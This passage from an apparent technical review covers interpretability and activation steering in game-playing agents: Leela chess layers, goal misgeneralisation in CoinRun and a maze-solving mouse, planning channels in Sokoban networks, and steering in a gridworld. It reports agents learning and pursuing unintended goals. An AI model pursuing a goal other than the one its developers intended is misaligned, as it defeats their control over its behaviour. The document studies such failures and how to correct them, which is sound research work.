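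Suppose a quiet move raises the safety of the player's own king by 20 points and an attacking move lowers it by 30. If a layer gives the quiet move a probability of 25% and the attacking move 75%, its Δc is −17.5. If a later layer reverses these probabilities, Δc rises to +7.5, so the later layer favors king safety more.

Across 10,000 positions from games between computers, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This preference is sensible in most games, but it works against the correct move when that move is a sacrifice.

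Stockfish's concepts are only handwritten proxies for whatever the network computes, and here they describe the position after a single move. A change in the layers' preferences could also coincide with the loss of a solution without causing it, so Sandmann and colleagues intervened on the activations.

### Steering against safety

They built a steering vector for each concept and layer. The gradient of the final Δc says how much the concept preference would rise for a small increase in each activation. They averaged it over the 64 squares of 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction v. They then changed the activations h at every square to

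h′ = h + α·r·v

where r is the average length of such an activation list at that layer and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the preference and a negative α weakens it. They tried strengths from 0.25 to 1.5 in both directions.

The best setting, at layer 13 with α = −0.5, weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. The edit is large, at half the typical length of the activations it changes. Without steering, the network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Steering raised this to 92.4% over 200 random splits, with the strength chosen on one half of the puzzles and tested on the other.

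On the full set, the edit gained 519 puzzles and lost 129 that the network had previously solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, after Sandmann and colleagues removed the 53 that also appeared in the general set. The 129 losses are a better guide to the edit's harm than the recovery rate, because the unsteered network fails every forgotten puzzle and so has no solutions there to lose.

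A large random disturbance might also dislodge a wrong answer, so the team tested 50 random vectors of the same length, choosing the best strength for each layer in the same way. Three of the four safety-related concepts beat the random vectors by a wide margin and helped at every layer. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last few layers. Some other concepts also beat the random vectors, but by less and not as consistently.

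With the vector applied, the network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Together with the total of 519 gains, these percentages imply that about 280 of the newly solved puzzles were forgotten ones and about 240, nearly half, had no earlier solution to recover. The edit makes the network's play more aggressive in general, which helps most often where a correct aggressive move was already available.

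The concepts might also work only because they mark certain types of move. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a vector that favoured all such moves would do well. Sandmann and colleagues measured how strongly each of 31 concepts tracks these move types and quiet moves. Concepts that tracked them more closely tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the safety-related concepts still did clearly better than this relationship predicts, and the concept for the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction by the most. Move types therefore seem to explain part of the effect.

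Steering also works early in the network. An edit at layer 2 that increased the preference for exposing the opponent's king reached 92.1%, though the network then failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that the edit recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its unsteered value through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer. The early edit therefore worked mainly by weakening the late override.

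Puzzles favour this kind of intervention because their winning move is often a sacrifice, while in an ordinary game the safe move is often right. Sandmann and colleagues tested the steered network on puzzles and not in full games, so the gain of nearly four percentage points is not evidence that it plays better overall. The steering and look-ahead experiments used a single network. How that network implements the preference for safety is unknown, so it is also unclear whether the same edit would work on another Leela network.

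### The training target and the network

The error could come from training. The policy is trained to match the search's visit shares, not puzzle solutions. If the search also favored the safe moves, the last layer would be reproducing its training targets.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training data. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and visited it most in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have been the solution. They conclude that the fault lies in the network, not in its objective.

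The numbers support that conclusion for each position on its own, but training minimises the average loss over many positions. On forgotten puzzles, the policy's loss against the search target is 2.22 for the final output and 1.72 for layer 13, so the last layer makes the prediction worse by about 0.5. On solved puzzles the losses are 0.52 and 1.03, so the last layer improves the prediction by about the same amount. If positions like the solved puzzles are more common in training, a layer with both effects still lowers the average loss. The objective favours the right move in each position, but it puts little pressure on the network to correct an error confined to rare positions.

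Sandmann and colleagues think the forgotten positions most likely never came up in training. Training on more such positions is a plausible remedy, since the search already supplies the right target, but the researchers did not try it.

### How search repairs the error

In normal use, Leela searches before it moves, and users can set how long. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on the number of nodes, or positions in the search tree. They compared the normal network with a version that takes its policy from layer 13 but keeps the full network's value estimate.

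| Search limit (nodes) | Solved with the normal policy | Solved with the layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search succeeds because the value estimate improves once the correct move is on the board. In the puzzle position, the network estimates the player's winning chance at 21.6% on average. After the correct move, the average estimate rises to 75.6%. The final policy still gives the correct move a median probability of 15.9%, so the search soon tries it, finds a high value and returns to it, as it did with the better move in the two-move example.

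Replacing the final policy with the one from layer 13 would be a poor fix for a network that plays without search, because it would lose the 600 Elo points that the last layer adds. The replacement looks more reasonable with search, since on the solved puzzles the layer 13 version got 76.7% right with one node but 98.6% with 8.

Sandmann and colleagues did not run a search with the steered network. The normal engine already solves 97.8% of the forgotten puzzles with 800 nodes, so steering could add at most 2.2 percentage points. It could also make the search worse, because steering at every position in the tree would alter the values that the search uses to correct the policy.

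## A maze-solving agent whose goal can be partly redirected

An edit to Leela's network may not affect the move it plays, because the search can override the network's preference. The agents in this section have no search and pick each action directly from the network's policy, so the effect of an edit shows immediately in their behavior. They learn to play single-player video games by reinforcement learning, without self-play.

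The most closely studied of these agents controls a mouse in a maze. Its developers rewarded it for reaching cheese that was always near the top-right corner, and it learned to head for the corner as well as for the cheese. Other researchers later found activations in its network that track the cheese's position. They could often draw the mouse towards a square of their choice by changing just one of these activations.

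### Learning the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which agents keep their skills in new situations but earn little reward because they pursue a different goal from the rewarded one. An agent that gets stuck in a new maze has a different problem, since its skills have failed to carry over.

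To separate the two cases formally, the team compared two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent was pursuing a goal, and the second is that it was following a simple rule that chooses an action from whatever the agent is facing. For each explanation, they averaged the probability of the path over many possible goals or rules. If the reward is low and the first probability is higher, the agent has misgeneralised. In a small grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that became random when the starting point moved. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so for video games the team proposed a goal that fitted the agent's behaviour and checked it with further tests.

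One of these games is CoinRun, from Procgen, a suite of games with program-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got through the levels but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

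In every training level, the same actions get the coin and reach the right-hand end, so pursuing either goal earns the 10 points at the same moment. The reward therefore doesn't favour one goal over the other during training. What the network learns depends on which goal is easier to learn, and running right doesn't require recognising a coin.

The reward distinguishes between the two goals in levels where they require different behaviour. If the coin is in a random place in 2% of levels, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.2 points out of 10 on average. In Langosco and colleagues' tests, that small loss was enough to greatly improve the agent's behaviour, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

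The original CoinRun agent's policy and value estimate had learned different wrong goals. The value estimate was highest near the end wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the team made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got that far, even though the value estimate peaked just before the wall. An AlphaZero-style program uses both outputs in its search, so correcting only one would leave the other error in place.

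In the maze game, the agent sees the whole maze and controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner. The only reward comes from reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse learned to go there and ignored cheese elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the cheese at random positions in a larger region around that corner. The mouse did better with cheese in other parts of the maze as the region grew, but location still influenced the mouse until the region was quite large.

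When the cheese is placed in a region of 5 × 5 squares, going to the corner no longer earns the full reward, because the cheese is often on another square. The agent can still earn it by heading for the corner and turning towards the cheese once it is close, which in training looks much the same as seeking the cheese from the start.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the 3.5-million-parameter network trained with the 5 × 5 region. They ran it in 5,239 new mazes with the cheese outside that region. Each maze had a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes.

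Always guessing that the mouse will go to the cheese would be right about 71% of the time, while a prediction from three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse is more likely to go to cheese that is near the top-right corner, few steps from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line. The distance to the corner matters most, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, so the evidence for its separate effect is weaker. Such an effect would be odd, because the mouse cannot walk through walls and only the number of steps should matter to an efficient one.

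Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that features of the maze determine which one it pursues. This fits its training, in which the mouse only found cheese near the corner.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers (32,768 in all), called channels, each covering the whole picture of the maze. The team looked through the channels while moving the cheese and found 11 whose positive values moved with it. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), in a blog post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, report that they first noticed channel 55 when setting all of its activations to zero made the mouse slightly less drawn to cheese and had no other visible effect.

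Mini and colleagues tested whether the 11 channels carry the cheese's position by replacing the channels' activations with those from a second maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The second figure would be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they must also carry other information that affects behaviour.

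The effect is less clear when averaged over all squares. Patching the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average when the cheese's position in the second maze was random, and by 0.88% when it was the same as in the first. For 11 randomly chosen other channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The team points out that such averages may hide large changes on a few important squares.

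### Moving the target with one number

Mini and colleagues then chose a square in the maze, set the one activation at the corresponding grid position in channel 55 to +5.5, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often walked towards that square instead of the cheese, but the edit sometimes failed to redirect it.

To measure the effect, they scored the shortest path from the start to each target square:

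P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · πₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps and each π is the probability that the edited policy gives to the next step. P is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so short and long paths can be compared fairly. The team removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a smaller edit of +1.0 in all 11 channels.

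These scores apply to each step, so the chance of following a whole path is much lower. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the whole path without deviating only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. It might still arrive after a detour or a pause, which the score doesn't count. The edit accounts for only part of the score, since the unedited mouse already tends to take steps that lead towards the top right.

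Placing real cheese on the target square, without any edit, gave higher scores than either edit. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find. Such redundancy makes control harder, because editing one copy of the information leaves the others pointing to any real cheese in the maze.

The gap could also arise because the edit is crude, changing only one value in a channel where real cheese affects many. Turner and colleagues tested this for channel 55 by replacing the whole grid with a smoother pattern, and the mouse was about as easy to redirect as before. This makes crudeness a less likely explanation, at least for that channel.

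The mouse is harder to steer to squares farther from the path between its starting corner and the top right. This is probably largely because the cheese was always near the top-right corner during training, so the network had little need to respond to cheese far from that path. It often doesn't respond to real cheese there, or to edits that imitate cheese. The edits still raised the score at every distance from the path. In a comment under the blog post, a team member guessed that the success rate was about 50% for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

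### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also made two steering vectors for the same point in the network, each with 32,768 numbers. To make the cheese vector, they ran the network with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step the mouse took.

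At the starting square, subtracting the vector is bound to work because it leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the activations are different and the vector no longer cancels the cheese's effect exactly. Across 100 mazes, the subtraction still greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding the vector had no effect on that probability. Turner and colleagues also added random numbers of similar size, which made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent.

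Subtracting the vector seems to work mainly by hiding the cheese. In many mazes, the mouse behaves just as it would with no cheese there, although in a few it doesn't. A vector from one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first. Adding the vector does nothing, possibly because it strengthens a signal that the network already detects clearly.

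In many mazes, walls keep the mouse out of the extreme top-right corner. To make the top-right vector, Turner (2023, *Maze-solving agents*) opened a path to that corner and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the vector drew the mouse more strongly towards the corner. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the whole vector had a strong one. Adding 20 times the vector made the mouse much more likely to go down or left.

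The top-right vector often transferred to other mazes, though one taken from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects. The cheese vector also worked on the other networks in the series, except the one trained with the cheese always in the corner, which never detoured to reach cheese.

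Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why. So neither vector has opposite effects when added and subtracted. A vector built from two contrasting situations captures whatever differs between them, which may not be what the policy acts on.

### A goal or a belief

In the comments on the original blog post, readers and team members discussed what channel 55 represents. The post had called it part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. One commenter thought it more likely represents the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief is what should change when the cheese moves.

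A team member replied that "motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a target, and that this part includes the target's location. Another reply said that different channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Channel 42, for example, influences the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

The answer affects whether the method could work on more capable agents. The commenter argued that editing beliefs won't reliably control such an agent, because once its plans are complicated enough, no one can tell which false belief would produce the desired behaviour. The team member agreed that this kind of redirection isn't very practical for highly capable systems, and said the work was mainly of interest for understanding how training produces goals.

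Most of the results fit the belief account. Real cheese attracts the mouse more strongly than the edits do, and subtracting the cheese vector has much the same effect as removing the cheese. Even the top-right vector comes from a change to the maze, so it may work by making a route to the corner seem open. Turner hypothesizes instead that it raises the priority of going there. The differences between channels are the best evidence for the team's view, since a simple record of the cheese's position would not explain them.

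Under either account, the edits only redirect the mouse's existing behaviour. They can change where it looks for cheese or how strongly the corner attracts it, but nothing in these experiments would make it wait at a fork or explore every dead end.

### Choosing among several targets

Researchers later studied how a network chooses among several targets in a maze. They trained a smaller network on Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks on the way to a gem. They then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could have taken the gem immediately.

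In this network, the same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one late layer made the agent go to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52% of the time, and it was hard to predict which number would favour which object. A more targeted edit, setting the activations for three arms of the maze to zero, sent the agent to the fourth arm in every test.

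Most of these results come from one saved version of a single network. They still suggest that the mouse's cheese channels may exist partly because it had only one kind of object to find, so a method that looks for one channel per goal may fail on an agent with several goals.

### Training for the intended goal

Developers can also try to prevent the wrong goal from forming. Spreading out the coins in CoinRun did this, but it required knowing which coincidence to break. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way of training that doesn't need this knowledge. It relies on regret, the shortfall from the best possible result in a level:

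regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V(π, θ) is the expected total reward of policy π in level θ, with later rewards counting for less, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. During training, an adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. Ordinary training instead maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 out of 1,000 mazes, and a corner-seeking mouse earns a reward of 1 in each of those and 0 in the remaining maze. Its average reward is 0.999, so ordinary training has little left to correct. The adversary would choose only the remaining maze, where the mouse's regret is 1.

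Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results about this difference, for rewards between 0 and 1. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than training's margin of error, ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. If a policy's worst-case regret is within that margin of the minimum, its reward is within the same margin of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. The first result shows only that this failure is possible, and in CoinRun, having 2% of levels distinguish the goals was enough to avoid most of it.

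In the team's experiments with grid mazes, ordinary training produced goal misgeneralisation, and the regret-based methods were more robust. These methods did not always find a policy with low worst-case regret, but the more advanced ones failed less often. The approach assumes that developers can generate levels that distinguish the goals and reward the agent correctly in them, which is easy with cheese in a maze but may not be elsewhere. The earlier *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly when it kept learning on the test levels without any reward information.

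Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that if an agent has already learned the wrong goal, that goal can survive retraining on the right one. They trained 12 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then retrained copies on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects to see which object in each pair it reached first.

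The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, so that the difference between two scores sets the probability of choosing one over the other. An object that leads by one point has a 73% probability of being chosen. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest, although training had never required the agents to choose between objects.

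Features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage of training, even when the second object did not share them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the second stage increased its value, and the new object's other feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

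Shape usually mattered more than colour in these agents. Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite in a maze agent they trained to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. A developer therefore can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will pursue. Brown and Young instead predict an agent's preferences from its training history. They represent the preferences with a few variables and simulate how the reward at each stage would change them. Their model predicts well even for types of training sequence it was not fitted to, but so far they have tried it only on small mazes with simple objects.

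## Sokoban agents: editing a plan inside the network

The edits to the maze agent changed where the mouse was heading, but the mouse still chose its own route there. In agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a small warehouse, researchers can also edit the route. These agents' networks hold a planned path for each box, square by square.

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor, with some boxes and an equal number of target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, and has to get every box onto a target. The player can push a box one square by walking into it, but can't pull it. A box in a corner stays there, so one push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and a playing area of 8 × 8 squares.

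### Planning without a search program

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). The version that later researchers examined has three layers, each with 32 channels. Each channel has one activation per square of the level, and the layers carry these activations over from one move to the next as memory. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move.

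The agent learns by trial and error. It earns points for putting a box on a target and for finishing the level, and it loses a little with every step. It has no search program and no model of the rules. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of the ordinary test levels.

Guez and colleagues found the first evidence that the network plans by forcing trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps before their first move. The agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, even though the level and the network's weights stayed the same. The wait would help an agent that extends a plan with every pass through its layers, but not one that only reacts to what it sees, because the picture didn't change.

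Extra passes could also help in other ways, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran a more specific test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In each level, one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. If the agent avoids this mistake by tracing a route back from the far end, it should need more time when the corridor is longer. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long and three when it was 14 squares long.

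Trained agents can also give themselves extra time to plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that their DRC agent often walks in circles early in a level, before pushes that it can't undo. Its internal plan changes 60% faster during these loops than at other times.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained probes for two concepts at each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

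Each probe's input was only one layer's 32 activations at a single square. The team scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. In the second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction, while a probe given only the square's contents scored at most 0.31. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probe's input improved its scores only slightly, so the network seems to store the plan for a square at that square's own position.

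Probe readings after each pass show the plan taking shape. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, until they meet. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would have shut it out, but within a few passes it had switched to a longer route. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such corrections happen. When the researchers removed a wall during play to open a shortcut, the agent changed its plan in some levels and kept the longer route in others.

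### Writing a different route

To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues added a steering vector to the 32 activations at each chosen square. Each vector consists of the weights the probe uses to detect a value such as "left" or "never", multiplied by a strength α, which was 1 in the main tests.

The test levels offered a short route and a long one, and without edits the agent took the short one. In half of the levels the routes were for the agent to walk, and in the other half they were for it to push a box along. The team added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent had set off along it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

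| Route edited | Layer | Success with probe vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well at changing the agent's path, though their results varied widely. In layer 3, the standard deviation across the five random probes was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of them must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. The agent had only two routes available, so almost any disturbance along the short one may be enough to send it down the other. The box edits in layer 3 are better evidence that the content of the vector matters, because random vectors rarely worked there. The 200 levels of each type came from only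 25 designs, each rotated and reflected in eight ways.

The edits failed when α was too small to change the plan or so large that it pushed the activations outside their training range. Editing more squares of the long route helped when α was low but hurt when it was high. Leaving out the "never" vectors lowered the success rate, much more for the agent's path than for the box's. The agent therefore seems to plan its own path largely by avoiding squares, and a direction vector alone is a weak way to redirect it.

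The same method can also improve play. Bush and colleagues made 200 corridor levels that the agent always failed when it had no waiting time. Adding one or two direction vectors near the entrance, in place of the plan it had no time to complete, let the agent solve such levels without waiting. Which vector worked better depended on the layer. In layer 2, a vector for the agent entering the corridor worked well, while a vector for pushing the box aside did no better than a random one. In layer 3, the box vector was much more effective than the agent vector.

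Ordinary levels leave less room for error, since a random change of direction may make them unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues edited plans in the hardest standard levels with a more precise method, which raised the probe's score for the chosen direction to a fixed value and set the other directions' scores to zero. Editing a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases. The agent tended not to follow edits that would have left a box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser count.

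### How the network extends a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues showed that researchers can read much of the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study and labelled 59 of them path channels. Twenty of these represent box pushes in one direction, ten represent the agent's moves in one direction, and 29 combine several directions. In a channel for pushing right, strong activation at a square means that a box there will go right.

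Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, then passes it to a short-term channel.

The network extends paths using convolution kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. Suppose a box should go right. The input activates the "right" channel beside the box. A forward kernel then computes each square's new activation partly from its left-hand neighbour, so the path extends one square to the right. A backward kernel uses the right-hand neighbour and extends a path leftwards from the target, towards the box. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn. These turning kernels have smaller weights, so paths tend to run straight until something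 blocks them.

Walls produce negative activations. When a path hits a wall, the same kernels carry these activations back along the path and erase its last few squares, so a different path can grow. To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues found cases in 512 levels where part of a plan had faded next to a negative activation, and made that activation positive. This kept the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term channels, perhaps because negative activations have other uses there.

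When two paths compete for the same box, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at each square, and one path wins. In a simplified example, "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and each pass multiplies a channel's activation by 1.5 and subtracts half of the other's. The gap doubles with each pass, so the activations are 0.65 and 0.45 after one pass and 0.95 and 0.15 after three. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

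To test the channel labels more broadly, the team also erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, which cut the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. The team then chose a different action for the agent, edited channels according to their labels, and counted how often the agent took the chosen action.

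| Activations edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels (two groups) | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box direction, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent direction, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels hold only the next move, so editing them is closer to overriding the agent's output than to changing its plan. The gain over the probe is large for the agent's own moves but small for boxes, where it may partly reflect the levels used, since the probe's figure comes from the hardest set. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so a probe-based edit changes some activations that have no effect on the plan.

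Knowing the kernels also let the researchers partly control how far ahead the network plans. On boards much larger than those in training, long paths fade before they connect. Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let the network solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 before. Larger factors sometimes left the plan stuck in a loop, with chaotic activations elsewhere on the board.

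### Changing the plan and changing the goal

All of these edits change how the agent gets boxes onto targets, but not its goal of getting them there. The edits are also temporary. In the 2024 study, once the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. The researchers suggest that this is partly because they edited only one square, while the activations at other squares still belonged to the old plan. The network's design probably contributes too. The picture of the level enters every layer on every pass, so the boxes and targets keep starting new paths that compete with the edited one.

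Editing the agent's goal would mean changing where its paths lead. The closest test edited the network using a probe trained to predict which target the agent would fill next. These edits worked in 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% by the generous count. The probe was poor, with an F1 of 0.54, so the network may represent its next target in a way that the probe missed. The kernels suggest another approach, which is to make the network register a target on an empty square. Since paths grow backwards from targets, this should start a path there, much as a false cheese signal drew the mouse to a chosen square. *Path Channels* does not report such a test.

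The agent's preference for short routes would be harder to edit, because no single activation seems to represent it. In one test level, Taufeeque and colleagues loaded the network's memory with two unfinished paths for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The agent took the longer path when both were two squares short of the target, but took the shorter one when the longer path had three squares to go. The network appears to choose whichever path connects first, which is usually the shorter one. A person can exploit this by giving a path a head start, but has to do so separately in each level.

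Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless argue that the path activations work as a learned value function, because they carry positive and negative information along a path and select between competing paths. They therefore call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. In 2024, the group had looked for a value attached to each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing plans' values. The newer account explains more of the behaviour, but it doesn't identify a component that someone could change to make the agent seek a different outcome.

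### How much depends on the grid

A Sokoban agent's plan is unusually easy to edit because a piece of it, such as "push right from here", has an obvious place on the board, and the network stores it in the matching place. The network applies the same kernels at every square, so a vector learned from many squares can work at any of them. The network's memory carries an edited plan into later passes, which extend it, so a researcher can write the first step of a route and let the kernels complete it.

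Four other DRC networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar path channels and kernels. Memory may not be essential for planning, since both Bush's and Taufeeque's teams found evidence of internal plans in a ResNet, a network that keeps the grid layout but carries nothing over between moves.

The grid seems to matter more. When Guez and colleagues replaced it with flat lists of activations, the network solved only 74% of ordinary levels. A small flat network also gained nothing from waiting, possibly partly because of its size. Leela's network has no such kernels, but its look-ahead is also tied to particular board squares.

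Neither Sokoban team claims the result is general. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, and their evidence from a second game, a small version of Pac-Man, is preliminary and also limited to a grid. Even in Sokoban, 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes its plan.

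## Steering vectors in a gridworld, chess and football

The edits to the maze and Sokoban agents mostly targeted particular squares, but many requests, such as having a football team pass more often, don't correspond to any square. Researchers can still compute a steering vector for such a request from examples of the behaviour. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shows that the usual way of computing this vector fails on a very simple choice. The paper proposes a replacement and tests it in a small gridworld, in chess and in simulated football, all without tree search.

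### Two routes to the same goal

The gridworld is a 3 × 3 board with a wall in the centre. The agent starts in the middle of the left edge and has to reach the middle of the right edge. It can go round the top or the bottom, and either route takes four moves. Its network has only 32 activations between input and output, and no memory of earlier squares. After Poupart and colleagues trained the agent only to reach the goal, it took the upper route with a probability of 0.43.

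They then tried to make the agent prefer one route while leaving its weights alone. Contrastive activation addition, a common method for language models, is the difference-of-averages approach to steering vectors. Here it compares every step of the successful runs in a wanted and an unwanted group, with strength α:

h′ = h + α·(mean of h in wanted runs − mean of h in unwanted runs)

The team also tried two related methods. K-Steer trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups and moves the activations towards what the classifier associates with the wanted group. COAST builds a filter that keeps activation patterns typical of wanted runs and weakens those typical of unwanted ones.

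| Method | Probability of the upper route when requested | Probability of the lower route when requested |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The contrastive vector did no better than a random one. With COAST, the agent chose almost evenly between routes regardless of which one the team requested, so COAST weakened the agent's existing preference but didn't let the team control it.

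### Why the contrast disappears at the fork

In a network without memory, the activations depend only on what the agent currently observes. At the starting square, the agent observes the same board in runs where it will go up and runs where it will go down, so the activations h are the same in both. Their difference is therefore h − h = 0, even though the agent chooses its route at this square.

The averaged vector isn't zero, because it also includes later squares. Take one direct run along each route, and write u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the activations on the next three squares of the upper route and l₁, l₂ and l₃ for those on the lower one. The vector is then

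(h + u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/4 − (h + l₁ + l₂ + l₃)/4 = (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − l₁ − l₂ − l₃)/4

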